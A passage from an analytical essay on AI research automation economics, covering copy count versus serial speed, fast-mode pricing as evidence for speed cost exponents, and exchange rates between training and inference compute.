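The forecast settles on 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens per second. Dean doesn't say how many chips share a model in this setup, but the bandwidth formula reproduces it with four chips and 300 copies per instance. Each pass then reads 12.5 TB at a combined 2,880 TB per second, which gives 230 passes per second, and 4,000 chips hold 1,000 such instances.

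| Setup on 4,000 chips | Chips per instance | Copies per instance | Total copies | Tokens per second per copy | Throughput (million tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most copies | 1 | 440 | 1,760,000 | 45 | 79 |
| Dean's choice | 4 | 300 | 300,000 | 230 | 69 |
| Fastest copies | 10 | 10 | 4,000 | 1,350 | 5.4 |

Compared with the setup that runs the most copies, Dean's choice makes each copy five times as fast and loses 13 percent of throughput, so the speed cost exponent η is below 0.1 over that range. Making each copy another six times as fast cuts throughput by a factor of 13, so η is about 1.4 over that range.

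The sudden rise comes from the small batch. When only ten copies share each 5 TB read, each token requires reading half a terabyte. The formula has no penalty for spreading a model over more chips, so a laboratory could instead serve 440 copies on every 30 chips. Each copy would still run at 1,350 tokens per second, but there would be almost 59,000 copies instead of 4,000, and throughput would match that of the slowest setup. Taken literally, Dean's arithmetic allows copies to run 30 times as fast without reducing throughput.

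On real hardware, communication delays between chips prevent this. Dean leaves them out and is fairly confident that they would not change the curves much, but Erdil's formula for the exchanges between chips suggests they would. With Dean's 250 layers and one microsecond per hop, the exchanges add 2 milliseconds to each pass on four chips, which slows Dean's choice from 230 tokens per second to about 160. They add 4.3 milliseconds on ten chips, which slows the fastest setup from 1,350 to about 200. A laboratory that switched from Dean's choice to the fastest setup would run one seventy-fifth as many copies, each only about a quarter faster. This correction is rough, since better links could shorten the delays and speculative decoding could produce several tokens per pass.

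Dean also counts only memory bandwidth, not arithmetic. At two operations per parameter, a 10-trillion-parameter model needs 2 × 10¹³ operations per token. In Dean's chosen setup, each chip produces about 17,000 tokens per second, which takes 3.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Dean rates the chip as equal to 100 H100s, or 10¹⁷ operations per second at 16-bit precision. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do four times as many operations per second at 4 bits as at 16. A 2027 chip with the same advantage would have to run at 86 percent of its peak, but Epoch AI's fit to benchmark data put real chips at 65 percent. At 65 percent, the 300,000 copies would get about 170 tokens per second each.

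The 25 GB of KV cache per copy implies tenfold compression, which the forecast doesn't state. With Dean's figures of 250 layers, 50,000 dimensions per layer and texts of 20,000 tokens, an uncompressed cache takes up about 250 GB at half a byte per value, and 300 of these would not fit in the memory of four chips. Tenfold compression seems attainable, since Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, imply a cache of only about 0.7 GB for a text of the same length. But 20,000 tokens is short for coding agents, for which Xie and colleagues found a median of about 96,000 tokens. With tenfold compression, texts of that length would slow Dean's choice to 70 tokens per second, or about five times human speed.

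Dean chooses 300,000 copies by assuming a roughly even preference for more copies and faster ones. The forecast calls this naive speculation and gives no argument for it. In ratio terms, 230 tokens per second is about midway between 45 and 1,350, but 300,000 copies is much closer to the maximum, at a sixth of it and 75 times the minimum. Whether a laboratory should choose an even balance depends on how well copies work in parallel and how often they wait for experiments, but the calculation includes neither. Dean expects the preference to move slightly towards speed in 2028, as additional copies bring diminishing returns.

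The forecast also gives two different workforces for the end of 2027. Its summary gives about 1 million copies at 50 times human speed, but its quarterly table gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second, or 32 times human speed. The first workforce would need 2.6 times the throughput of the second, though both use 6 percent of the laboratory's compute.

### Agents at work inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on its own use of agents. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports over 30,000 for the company and doesn't mention the platform. If the figure covers only that platform, the company's total is higher. Dean's forecast for the leading laboratory in early 2027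 is ten times 30,000.

The agents' compute use depends on their speed and the size of the model as well as their number. If each wrote 50 tokens per second without pause, they would produce 1.5 million tokens per second in total. At the 0.001 chip-seconds per token assumed earlier for a small model, this would take 1,500 H100s, and a model ten times the size would take 15,000. The human equivalent is also uncertain. The same tokens equal the thinking of about 112,000 people at Dean's exchange rate, or of 5,400 at a million tokens per hour of human work.

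Anthropic also said it analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions in August. If they all came from these 30,000 agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds, enough time to write 4,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second. We can't tell from the published figures whether the agents write that much between actions or spend most of the time waiting for programs to finish.

Counting agents is also a poor way to tell how much of its research a company has automated. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that existing data, mainly capability benchmarks, may not reflect automation in practice. One metric they propose is the capital share of AI R&D spending, which would capture a move to larger or faster models even if the number of agents stayed the same.

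The number of agents also doesn't show how much research they produce. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and staff interviews. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, mainly to human researchers using models as assistants. Employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These estimates came from informal polls and interviews and may be too high, or much of the individual gains may not speed up the laboratory as a whole.

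ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. Outsiders have even less evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers move faster.

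## What buyers pay for speed

Since February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have each sold the same models at more than one speed. Their prices give a second way to estimate the speed cost exponent η, and might also show how much buyers value serial speed.

### Fast and ultrafast service

Anthropic introduced a *fast mode* for Claude Opus 4.6 on 7 February. Willison (2026), in *Claude*, reported that it cost $30 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, six times the usual $5 and $25, with half off until 16 February. Anthropic said fast mode ran 2.5 times as fast. Prompts of more than 200,000 tokens also cost six times the usual price in fast mode, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*.

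The implied η is the logarithm of the price ratio divided by the logarithm of the speed ratio. For Opus 4.6, this is ln 6 / ln 2.5, or about 1.96. Journal du Net's *IA : OpenAI, Google et Anthropic déplacent la bataille sur la vitesse* (2026) notes that Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in May at the same standard price. Opus 4.8's fast mode costs $10 and $50, twice the standard price, for the same gain in speed, so its implied η is ln 2 / ln 2.5, or about 0.76.

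Those terms have since become common. Anthropic applies them to Opus 5.5 and *Claude Fable 5.2*, which costs $8 and $40 at standard speed and $16 and $80 in fast mode. OpenAI adopted them for GPT-5.6 Sol on 30 July, as announced in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). Its earlier fast mode for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding agent, was a worse deal, running 1.5 times as fast for 2.5 times the cost, according to the website Prism Specs.

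OpenAI also sells a much faster tier. Its *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced in August that GPT-5.6 Sol would run on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens per second, as much as 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54. OpenAI gave no price for this preview, and its November price list, *Flagship models*, still has none for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The list does price Ultrafast for newer models. GPT-6 Astra costs $60 and $300, six times its standard rate. IT之家's *最高每秒 300 个词元：OpenAI 推出 GPT‑6 Astra Ultrafast 服务* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports up to six times the standard speed for developers and up to eight times, or 300 tokens per second, in Codex. For GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI charges three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times after that. *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT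 ve Codex'e Getirdi*, an article on the Turkish site Webtekno, reports a speed gain of up to 4.5 times for these two models.

| Service | Speed | Price per token | Implied η | Cost per hour of running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 fast, introductory price | 2.5× | 3× | 1.20 | 7.5× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 fast, full price | 2.5× | 6× | 1.96 | 15× |
| GPT-5.5 fast, in Codex | 1.5× | 2.5× | 2.26 | 3.8× |
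| Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 fast | 2.5× | 2× | 0.76 | 5× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol fast | 2.5× | 2× | 0.76 | 5× |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | 6× | 6× | 1.00 | 36× |
| GPT-6.2 Ultrafast, to February 2027 | 4.5× | 3× | 0.73 | 13.5× |
| GPT-6.2 Ultrafast, from March 2027 | 4.5× | 6× | 1.19 | 27× |

Fast mode raises the hourly cost of a copy much more than the price per token, because a fast copy also writes more tokens in an hour. A task that takes a million output tokens costs $20 on Opus 5.5 at standard speed and $40 in fast mode. If the standard copy writes 50 tokens per second, it writes 180,000 in an hour, for $3.60. The fast copy writes 450,000, for $18, which is five times as much. A laboratory that paid these prices would give up five standard copies for every fast one, or fifteen at Opus 4.6's full price.

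The true exponents are probably somewhat higher. The companies advertise speeds of "up to" 2.5 times, and customers who get less pay the same price. A faster model also doesn't shorten the time a task spends running tools. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, reports a test by Cerebras on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, in which Ultrafast finished the work only 5.6 times as fast as standard service. If it really generated tokens 14 times as fast, about 12 percent of the original time was spent on something other than generating tokens. With that same 12 percent, a mode that generates tokens 2.5 times as fast would finish tasks only 2.1 times as fast, and twice the price would imply an exponent of 0.92 rather than 0.76.

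### Discounts for waiting

Both companies also charge less for slower service. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a 50 percent discount for batches of requests that the company can process later, and OpenAI offers the same discount. OpenAI also takes 30 percent off background requests that it has up to two hours to complete, and 40 percent off those that it has up to eight hours to complete. A token from Opus 5.5 costs four times as much in fast mode as in a batch.

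We can't calculate η from these discounts, because neither company promises a particular number of tokens per second. The customer accepts a later deadline, and the model may write just as fast once it starts. Quadrupling the window from two hours to eight lowers the price only from 70 to 60 percent of standard. If we treated that as a fourfold drop in speed, the exponent would be about 0.11.

The discount probably reflects idle hardware, because a provider can hold these requests until other customers need fewer chips. SemiAnalysis's benchmarks support this explanation, since serving users at 13 tokens per second instead of 18 saved no chip time.

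An AI researcher can make little use of such discounts because it usually needs the result of one step before it can choose the next. An agent that made 100 calls one after another and waited two hours for each would take more than eight days. Anthropic's hosted agents don't get the batch discount. A laboratory could still use deferred processing for independent jobs, such as grading thousands of finished answers.

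### The revealed-preference argument

Economists often infer what something is worth to buyers from what they give up to get it, a method called *revealed preference*. A fast copy does 2.5 times the work of a standard copy in the same time, at twice the price per token, so a customer who buys one could have run five standard copies for the same money. This customer seems to believe that the five standard copies would get no more done than the fast one. If AI research resembles the customer's work, a laboratory should also choose the fast copy.

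The implied returns to extra copies are low. If five copies did only 2.5 times the work of one, the parallel exponent λ would be 0.57. A customer who bought fast Opus 4.6 at full price could have bought fifteen copies instead, which implies a λ of at most 0.34.

The argument depends on four doubtful assumptions: that customers buy fast mode in meaningful amounts, that they pay only for speed, that they are choosing between one fast copy and several slow ones, and that a lab faces the same choice at a similar price.

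### Price and cost

Prices do not always follow the cost of the service. The implied η for Opus 4.6 rose from 1.20 to 1.96 when Anthropic's introductory discount ended, and that for GPT-6.2 Ultrafast will rise from 0.73 to 1.19 on 1 March 2027, a date OpenAI announced in advance. Anthropic also charges the same fast price per token for texts of any length up to a million tokens, although a longer KV cache takes more time to read. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol's work on its own serving software had helped cut the cost of running it by 20 percent, but left Sol's standard price unchanged.

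This doesn't weaken the revealed-preference argument much, because customers respond to the price they face, whatever the service costs the seller. But the exponents in the table may not describe the hardware. Suppose a provider spends $5 to produce a million standard tokens and sells them for $25. If a million fast tokens cost $40 to produce and sell for $50, the price doubles but the cost rises eightfold. The η calculated from prices is then 0.76, while the true η is 2.27.

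A provider that is short of chips has a reason not to set prices like that, because in the example a chip would earn only a quarter as much per hour producing fast tokens as standard ones. If the provider could sell all the standard tokens it could make, it would offer fast mode at twice the price only if fast tokens took no more than about twice the chip time. On this reasoning, η is at most 0.76 for a 2.5-fold speedup. This limit is above the value of about 0.5 implied by comparing TileRT with conventional software, and below the average of 1.4 for the conventional setup that went from 25 to 260 tokens per second.

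This limit would not hold if a company sold fast mode cheaply to win customers, which seems quite possible because the two companies' terms match so closely. Still, prices are probably better evidence of the cost of providing speed than of its value.

### Customers who sit and wait

The most serious problem is that many buyers are people watching an agent work. The Opus 5.5 task that takes an hour and costs $3.60 in output tokens at standard speed takes 24 minutes and costs $7.20 in fast mode. The extra $3.60 saves 36 minutes, so fast mode is worth buying if the time of the person who would otherwise sit idle is worth more than $6 an hour. At Opus 4.6's prices, the threshold was $37.50 an hour. If the agent also reads 25 cached tokens for every token it writes, the threshold for Opus 5.5 rises to $7.50.

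A software engineer's time generally costs their employer more than any of these amounts, so buying fast mode could be reasonable even if five standard copies would do five times the work of one. These purchases therefore don't establish the values of λ calculated above.

The companies' own advice fits this explanation. Anthropic recommends fast mode for rapid code changes, live debugging and tight deadlines, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks. It advertises Fable 5.2 as able to work for days while coordinating more than a thousand subagents. That is about as close to an automated laboratory as any product it sells, and its documentation still recommends standard speed for such long tasks. Er likewise suggests that engineers keep using standard processing to run routine tasks in parallel, even though Cerebras earns money from the fast tier.

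The best reply is that people in a laboratory wait too. OpenAI's researchers often launch a batch of experiments overnight and read the results in the morning, and the company expects Ultrafast to let them run several rounds in a working day. As long as people direct the research, a laboratory should count their time as a cost, just as any other customer does.

Other expensive resources can also sit idle while an AI researcher works. If a thousand H100s rented at $2 an hour each were idle while an agent decided what to run next, saving 36 minutes would be worth $1,200. But a laboratory can usually give idle chips another job from the queue, and an idle agent's share of inference compute to another agent. So the cost of idle resources justifies paying for speed at particular moments, but it doesn't show that a laboratory should run all its agents in fast mode.

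### Rationing and unknown sales

List prices are a weaker guide to how much customers value speed because providers limit how much of it they can buy. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast to a select group and said it would extend access as capacity grew. Anthropic sets a separate limit on fast mode and returns customers to standard speed when they reach it. OpenAI's *Fast mode* warns that customers whose traffic increases too quickly may also be returned to standard speed, and advises against running large batch jobs in this mode. Access has since widened for some models, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists both faster modes as available to all users of GPT-6 Astra.

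If a company has to ration a fast service, some customers would probably pay more than the listed price, so the premium underestimates what speed is worth to them. But the premium also pays for things other than speed. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* promises more consistent service during peak demand as well as faster tokens. Fireworks AI, which hosts models for other companies, sells a priority tier for reliability and a separate fast tier for speed. And because Anthropic's fast mode has its own usage limits, a customer who has run out of standard capacity might use it just to get more tokens. Speed alone could therefore be worth less than the premium, even to customers who pay it.

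Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes the share of its tokens that it sells in fast mode, so the number of buyers who pay the premium is unknown. A premium that nobody pays would not be evidence of what speed is worth. Some buyers probably do pay it, since Anthropic has extended fast mode to several newer models and OpenAI has added a tier that costs 36 times as much per hour. But Anthropic has also cut its fast-mode price from six times the standard price to twice, perhaps because serving had become cheaper or because too few customers were willing to pay six times.

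Customers who could have used fast mode but stayed with standard speed valued a fast token at less than two standard ones. The largest customers, whose workloads are most like a laboratory's, may not pay the published prices, because Anthropic negotiates volume discounts individually.

### A laboratory's own price

A laboratory that runs its own model doesn't pay the list price, but list prices are still a fair guide to what it gives up if it would otherwise sell the output of the same chips. If it has already reserved a fixed set of chips for its AI researchers, as in Dean's forecast, only the extra chip time matters, and the speed-cost frontier of its own hardware is a better guide.

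Laboratories' use of their own models is therefore more informative than their customers' purchases. Anthropic said its teams had been building with the faster Opus 4.6 before it went on sale. At OpenAI, developers have used Ultrafast to investigate outages and to search and summarize information for research. Er quotes an OpenAI researcher who used to wait a couple of minutes for a task and now gets the result before turning to something else. These people chose speed without paying a retail markup, which is good evidence that it was useful to them, although each example again involves a person who was waiting.

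For work that keeps a person waiting, a token at 2.5 times the speed is worth at least two standard tokens to the customers who buy it, and it was worth at least six to anyone who paid full price for Opus 4.6 in fast mode. For AI researchers that work unattended, the prices show only that a fast token is worth at least one standard token, which is true anyway because a fast copy can do anything a slow one can. Anthropic advises running long autonomous tasks at standard speed, which suggests that a fast token is worth less than two standard ones to such agents. This is weak evidence, because a company with limited fast capacity may prefer to keep it for customers who would notice the difference. The share of a laboratory's own unattended agents that it runs in fast mode would be much better evidence, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published it.

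## A larger model or more thinking by a smaller one

A copy in fast mode finishes sooner, but it makes the same mistakes as a standard copy. A laboratory that wants better work can run a larger model or let a smaller one think for longer. Both options use more inference compute per task. For many tasks, one can replace the other, and researchers have tried to measure the exchange rate.

### The price of a larger model

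Models trained with more compute are usually larger. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, and generating a token takes about two per parameter. Since DeepMind's Chinchilla model of 2022, the standard recipe has been to increase parameters and training text in proportion, so ten times the training compute gives a model with about 3.2 times the parameters. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, found that the compute needed to generate one token is close to the square root of the training compute, though individual models vary a lot. GPT-3, for example, took 3 × 10²³ operations to train and takes 3 × 10¹¹ to generate a token.

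Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* notes that cost per token is proportional to model size for short texts. Each token from the model with ten times the training compute therefore costs about 3.2 times as much. By Erdil's square-root rule, the larger model's top speed is about 56 percent of the smaller one's. With a fixed budget, a laboratory could run fewer than a third as many copies of the larger model at the same speed.

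The larger model does better with the same amount of thinking. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one took about nine times as much compute to train, and it scored higher at every token budget. The square-root relation would have predicted that it needs three times as much compute per token. The difference is smaller because both models use only part of their parameters for each token, 5.1 billion for the larger and 3.6 billion for the smaller, so the relation is only a rough guide for sparse models like these.

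### Longer thinking and repeated attempts

A small model can partly make up for its size by writing more tokens. It can reason through intermediate steps, notice errors and change its approach before it answers. Several copies can also attempt the same problem, with a test, a vote or another model picking one of the answers. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.2, ten attempts give an 89 percent chance.

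Ten attempts run in parallel can use the same number of tokens as one chain of reasoning with ten times as many steps, but the chain takes ten times as long to write because each step depends on the previous ones.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that a laboratory can fit the amount of thinking to the task. It might use 1,000 times as much compute on a hard mathematics problem as on a simple question, whereas a larger model uses more compute on every task. But if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can work on only 1 percent as many tasks at once, or on the same number at a hundredth of the speed.

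### Exchange rates

Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how much extra inference compute replaces a given amount of training compute. They looked at several techniques, including repeated attempts and search, and concluded that the ratio depends mainly on the kind of task.

| Kind of task | Training compute saved | Extra inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10× | 10–100× |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or separable parts | 100× | 100–1,000× |
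| Tasks with cheaply checked answers and many parallel attempts | 1,000–10,000× | 100,000–1,000,000× |

The figures for most language tasks exclude tasks that need specific facts or very concrete skills, such as knowing which words rhyme. A model that never learned a fact usually can't work it out by thinking longer.

Some of the evidence comes from the board game Hex. Jones (2021) studied the tradeoff between training and search there in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, and Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended that work with systems of different sizes that could search more or fewer positions before each move. Weak players needed about 40 times as much search to make up for a 10-fold cut in training, while strong players needed only 13 times as much to make up for a 40-fold cut. The tradeoff disappeared near perfect play, where a system needed both training and search.

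They also fitted curves to results from AlphaCode, DeepMind's program-writing system. When AlphaCode could submit only ten of the programs it generated for each problem, cutting training compute by a factor of 10 took about 28 times as much inference compute. Beyond a certain number of attempts, accuracy stopped rising because AlphaCode's filter did not always choose the best programs to submit. When a problem counted as solved if any generated program was correct, accuracy kept rising over the whole range of the data. The largest exchange in the table relies on extending this curve to about twice that range, and Villalobos and Atkinson have little confidence in it. On a mathematics benchmark, the accuracy of Google's Minerva plateaued even when any correct attempt counted.

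Ruiloba Portilla's estimate covers the reasoning models that have appeared since. He made it during a fellowship with the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international agreement to prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Such a limit would achieve little if developers could make up for any reduction in training with more inference. Ruiloba Portilla combined benchmark results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis with estimates of training compute, mostly from Epoch AI. He grouped the models by training compute and averaged the ten best scores at each of eight levels of token use.

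On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70 percent. Models trained with 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. Ruiloba Portilla reports that one order of magnitude less training compute requires 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, or about 25 times the tokens, but these token counts imply only 1.16. Both values fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's range for most language tasks.

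Each token from the smaller model takes less compute, so the difference in compute is smaller than the difference in tokens. If each takes 1/3.2 as much compute as a token from the larger model, the smaller model needs between 4.6 and 8 times as much inference compute to match the larger one. A single copy writing all its tokens in sequence at top speed would also need 8 to 14 times as long as the larger model.

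A laboratory that has already trained both models has to compare only the inference compute they use per task. On questions like those in GPQA, the larger model would use less, although it uses more per token. On tasks that both models get right without extra thinking, the smaller one uses about a third as much compute as the larger.

The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of training compute. Models trained with more compute tend to be newer, and Ruiloba Portilla found that newer models score higher with the same number of tokens, so some of the 10²⁵ group's advantage could come from better training methods. The training compute of most commercial models is also an estimate, and the benchmarks lean towards science and mathematics questions with answers that are easy to mark.

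### The plateau and the harder tasks

More tokens eventually stopped helping in every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined. In most periods, the model that used the most tokens did not get the highest score. Over time, the scores at any given token budget rose, and on two of the four benchmarks the budget at which scores peaked kept growing. He found no steady trend in how much each extra token raised the score.

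The benefit of extra thinking also depended on model size. Ruiloba Portilla compared how much the two gpt-oss models gained when they moved from low to high reasoning effort. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the same proportional increase in tokens raised the larger model's score 5.15 times as much as the smaller one's. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more. The larger model's relative gain tended to be greater on harder benchmarks, and perhaps on those with longer tasks, though the ordering was not exact.

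One plausible reason is that the smaller model does well on easy tasks with a little thinking, but on hard ones keeps making errors that more thinking doesn't correct. If so, a laboratory should be wary of applying exchange rates from exam questions to research, which is hard and takes a long time, because the rate there would be worse for the small model. But each slope comes from only two reasoning settings, and the comparison from one pair of models.

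### From a curve to a decision

A curve showing a small model catching up with a large one isn't by itself enough reason for a laboratory to switch. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, reviews the evidence on dividing resources between building AI systems and running them, and finds the same gaps in many studies. Some experiments count a question as solved if any of 100 attempts is correct, but a user receives only one answer. Some use the benchmark's answer key to choose that answer or to decide how much compute each question gets. Others leave out some of the resources used, such as those for training the model that chooses the answer.

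In one of Emadi's worked examples, the budget is 12 units of compute, and each attempt uses one unit and succeeds a fifth of the time. One selector uses 0.1 units per attempt and finds a correct answer 65 percent of the time when there is one. A better selector uses 0.8 units per attempt and finds it 95 percent of the time.

| Selector | Attempts | Chance that one is correct | Chance that the chosen answer is correct |
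|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 10 | 89% | 58% |
| Better | 6 | 74% | 70% |

The team with fewer attempts does better. With the low-compute selector, no number of attempts could raise final accuracy above 65 percent. An experiment that reported only the chance of at least one correct answer would lead readers to choose the wrong system.

Weak models face a further problem when the checker makes mistakes. In another of Emadi's examples, a system makes one attempt at a time and stops when a checker accepts an answer. The checker accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 5 percent of wrong ones. If a fifth of the attempts are correct, 82 percent of the accepted answers are correct. Suppose a smaller model is correct on only 2 percent of its attempts. With the same checker, 27 percent of its accepted answers are correct. Allowing more attempts would make either model more likely to return an answer,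 but wouldn't make that answer more likely to be correct.

AI researchers have no list of correct answers to check their proposals against. A team that proposes 100 changes to a training method can find the best one by testing them all, but this uses experiment compute, which a laboratory may need even more than inference compute. A larger model whose proposals were right more often would need fewer experiments. A benchmark that counts only tokens would not measure this advantage.

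Some experiments favor the smaller model. Emadi describes work by Wu and colleagues in which small models with a good search method beat larger ones on mathematics problems when both used the same compute. He doesn't dispute the result, but it was shown only for the models, problems and scoring methods they tested. In a comparison by Snell and colleagues, the small model could replace a larger one only if it already had a useful success rate.

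### Tasks that no amount of thinking reaches

Epoch AI has built the exchange rate between training and inference compute into two models of the economics of AI. The simpler one, in *Train once, deploy many*, assumes that doubling the inference compute I doubles a model's output, and that a factor of ten in training compute T can always replace c factors of ten in inference compute. Output is then proportional to I·Tᶜ. Epoch AI suggests that c is around 1, in which case a model trained with ten times the compute does about ten times as much work with each unit of inference compute. But Epoch AI expects the second assumption to hold only over a few factors of ten.

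*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's larger model of how automation affects the economy, puts an explicit limit on the exchange. It measures a model's ability by its effective training compute, which is the number of operations adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If the training run used C, and a task receives ι times the minimum inference compute, the model can reach tasks that would otherwise require a training run of

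reach = C · ι^(1/m), where ι ≤ ι_max

The parameter m is the number of factors of ten in inference that replace one factor of ten in training. The default is 2, so 100 times the inference replaces ten times the training. The default cap ι_max is 100,000. Part of the range between the minimum and this cap comes from thinking longer, and part comes from investing less in making the model efficient to run, since the minimum assumes that the developer has already made it as efficient as possible.

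A task that requires effective training compute D then costs the following multiple of its minimum inference compute:

cost multiple = max(1, D/C)ᵐ

If the multiple exceeds ι_max, the model can't do the task at all. With the default values, extra inference can extend a model's reach by a factor of √100,000, or about 316.

Suppose a laboratory has a small model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, *GATE*'s default for the largest training run at the start of 2025, and a large model trained with ten times as many. It wants to find a subtle bug in a training program, which requires 5 × 10²⁶ training operations, and to design a better training method, which requires 5 × 10²⁸. Each task would take at least one chip-hour.

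| Task | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Find the bug (inside the small model's cap) | 100 chip-hours | 1 chip-hour |
| Design the method (beyond the small model's cap) | impossible | 10,000 chip-hours |

With 1,000 chips, the large model could find 1,000 such bugs in an hour and the small model only ten. The design task requires 1,000 times the small model's training compute, but extra thinking can make up for a factor of only 316, so no increase in the laboratory's inference budget would let the small model do it. The large model has to make up only a factor of 100, so it could finish the task in ten hours if the work can be spread over all the chips.

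These results depend heavily on the parameters. With Ruiloba Portilla's rate of 1.4 instead of 2, the small model would find the bug in 25 chip-hours. Under the same cap of 100,000, extra thinking would multiply its reach by about 3,700, so it could also design the training method, in roughly 16,000 chip-hours. But with m = 2 and a cap of 1,000, at the low end of *GATE*'s range, extra thinking would multiply a model's reach by only 32, and even the large model could not do the design task.

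*GATE* also ignores the higher cost of a large model's tokens, because it assumes that the newest model does every task. Epoch AI expects this to have little effect on its economic forecasts, but the difference in cost could matter to a laboratory. If the large model's tokens cost 3.2 times as much, it would still find the bug at about one-thirtieth of the small model's cost. On any task the small model can also do, the large model would cost 3.2 times as much for the same result. A laboratory might therefore want to run both.

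Whether there is a real cap depends on how well the work can be checked. If a program can recognize a correct answer with certainty, a model that succeeds once in a million attempts will eventually solve the problem, given a large enough budget. If no reliable check exists, the selector's mistakes cap performance, as in Emadi's example. Much of AI research lies in between. Researchers can measure whether a new method trains a model faster, but only by running the experiment, and they may not know for months whether a line of research is worth pursuing.

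Ord is more optimistic about extra inference than *GATE*'s defaults imply. In one of his examples, 10,000 times the inference lets a model trained with 10²⁴ operations perform like one trained with 10²⁷, whereas with *GATE*'s defaults it would match only one trained with 10²⁶. Ruiloba Portilla thinks that the plateaus in his data slightly weaken Ord's argument. Still, developers have raised the amount of compute at which performance plateaus. As Ord notes, OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest earlier reasoning model.

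### Distillation

A laboratory can also transfer part of a large model's ability to a smaller one through *distillation*, which trains the small model to reproduce the large model's answers to many questions. This takes extra compute in training, but the small model then takes less compute to run than the large one.

Extra training compute that lets a model use less compute per token can be recovered quickly when the model writes as much as a team of AI researchers would. Training GPT-3 took as much compute as it would use to write a trillion tokens, and a team that produces a million tokens per second would write that many in less than 12 days. Another way to trade training compute for inference compute is to train a smaller model on more text. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that this takes 100 times the training compute to cut the compute per token tenfold. At that average rate, doubling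 GPT-3's training compute would cut its compute per token by about 30 percent, and the team would recover the extra training compute in about 40 days.

Emadi warns that distilling a large model into a small one doesn't guarantee that the small one keeps every skill. Ruiloba Portilla cites a finding by Huang and colleagues that a model below a critical size can't learn rare and complex tasks, even with unlimited data, because common tasks take up its limited capacity. Research probably includes many rare and complex tasks.

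The same technique can also reduce the compute needed for long thinking. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero used a neural network to guide a search through thousands of possible continuations, and the search chose much stronger moves than the network did alone. DeepMind then trained the network to choose the search's moves, and repeated the process with the improved network. Ord calculates that this cycle ran about 1,160 times over 29 million games.

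The final system had an Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. The best human players have ratings in the low 3,000s. Distillation had produced a network that played like a professional without search, but search still added more than 2,000 points. If language models behave similarly, distillation would improve their performance before any longer thinking, and longer thinking would still add a lot. Ord is unsure whether repeated distillation would work for them, and in October 2025 he saw no sign that a laboratory had succeeded with it.

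Comparisons between large and small models can go out of date within months, partly because of distillation, better hardware, better training methods and the trend towards smaller models trained on more text. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models are shrinking by about 42 percent a year relative to the size that the Chinchilla recipe would give them. He also tracked the price of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks, with the cheapest model that reached a given score. The median decline was 73-fold per year. The weighted average was 27-fold without one extreme group and 32,000-fold with it.

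If a laboratory's own costs for work of a given quality fell as quickly as these prices, by a factor of 27 to 73 per year, the small model's estimated disadvantage on GPQA, a factor of 4.6 to 8 in compute, would disappear in four to eight months. This comparison is rough, because prices also fall when companies accept lower margins. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* also reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

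Large models also improve during those months. A new small model might do what last year's large one did at a fraction of the cost, while the hardest research tasks still require the newest large model. A laboratory would have to reassess with each generation which of its tasks the small model can now do.

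## Mixture-of-experts models

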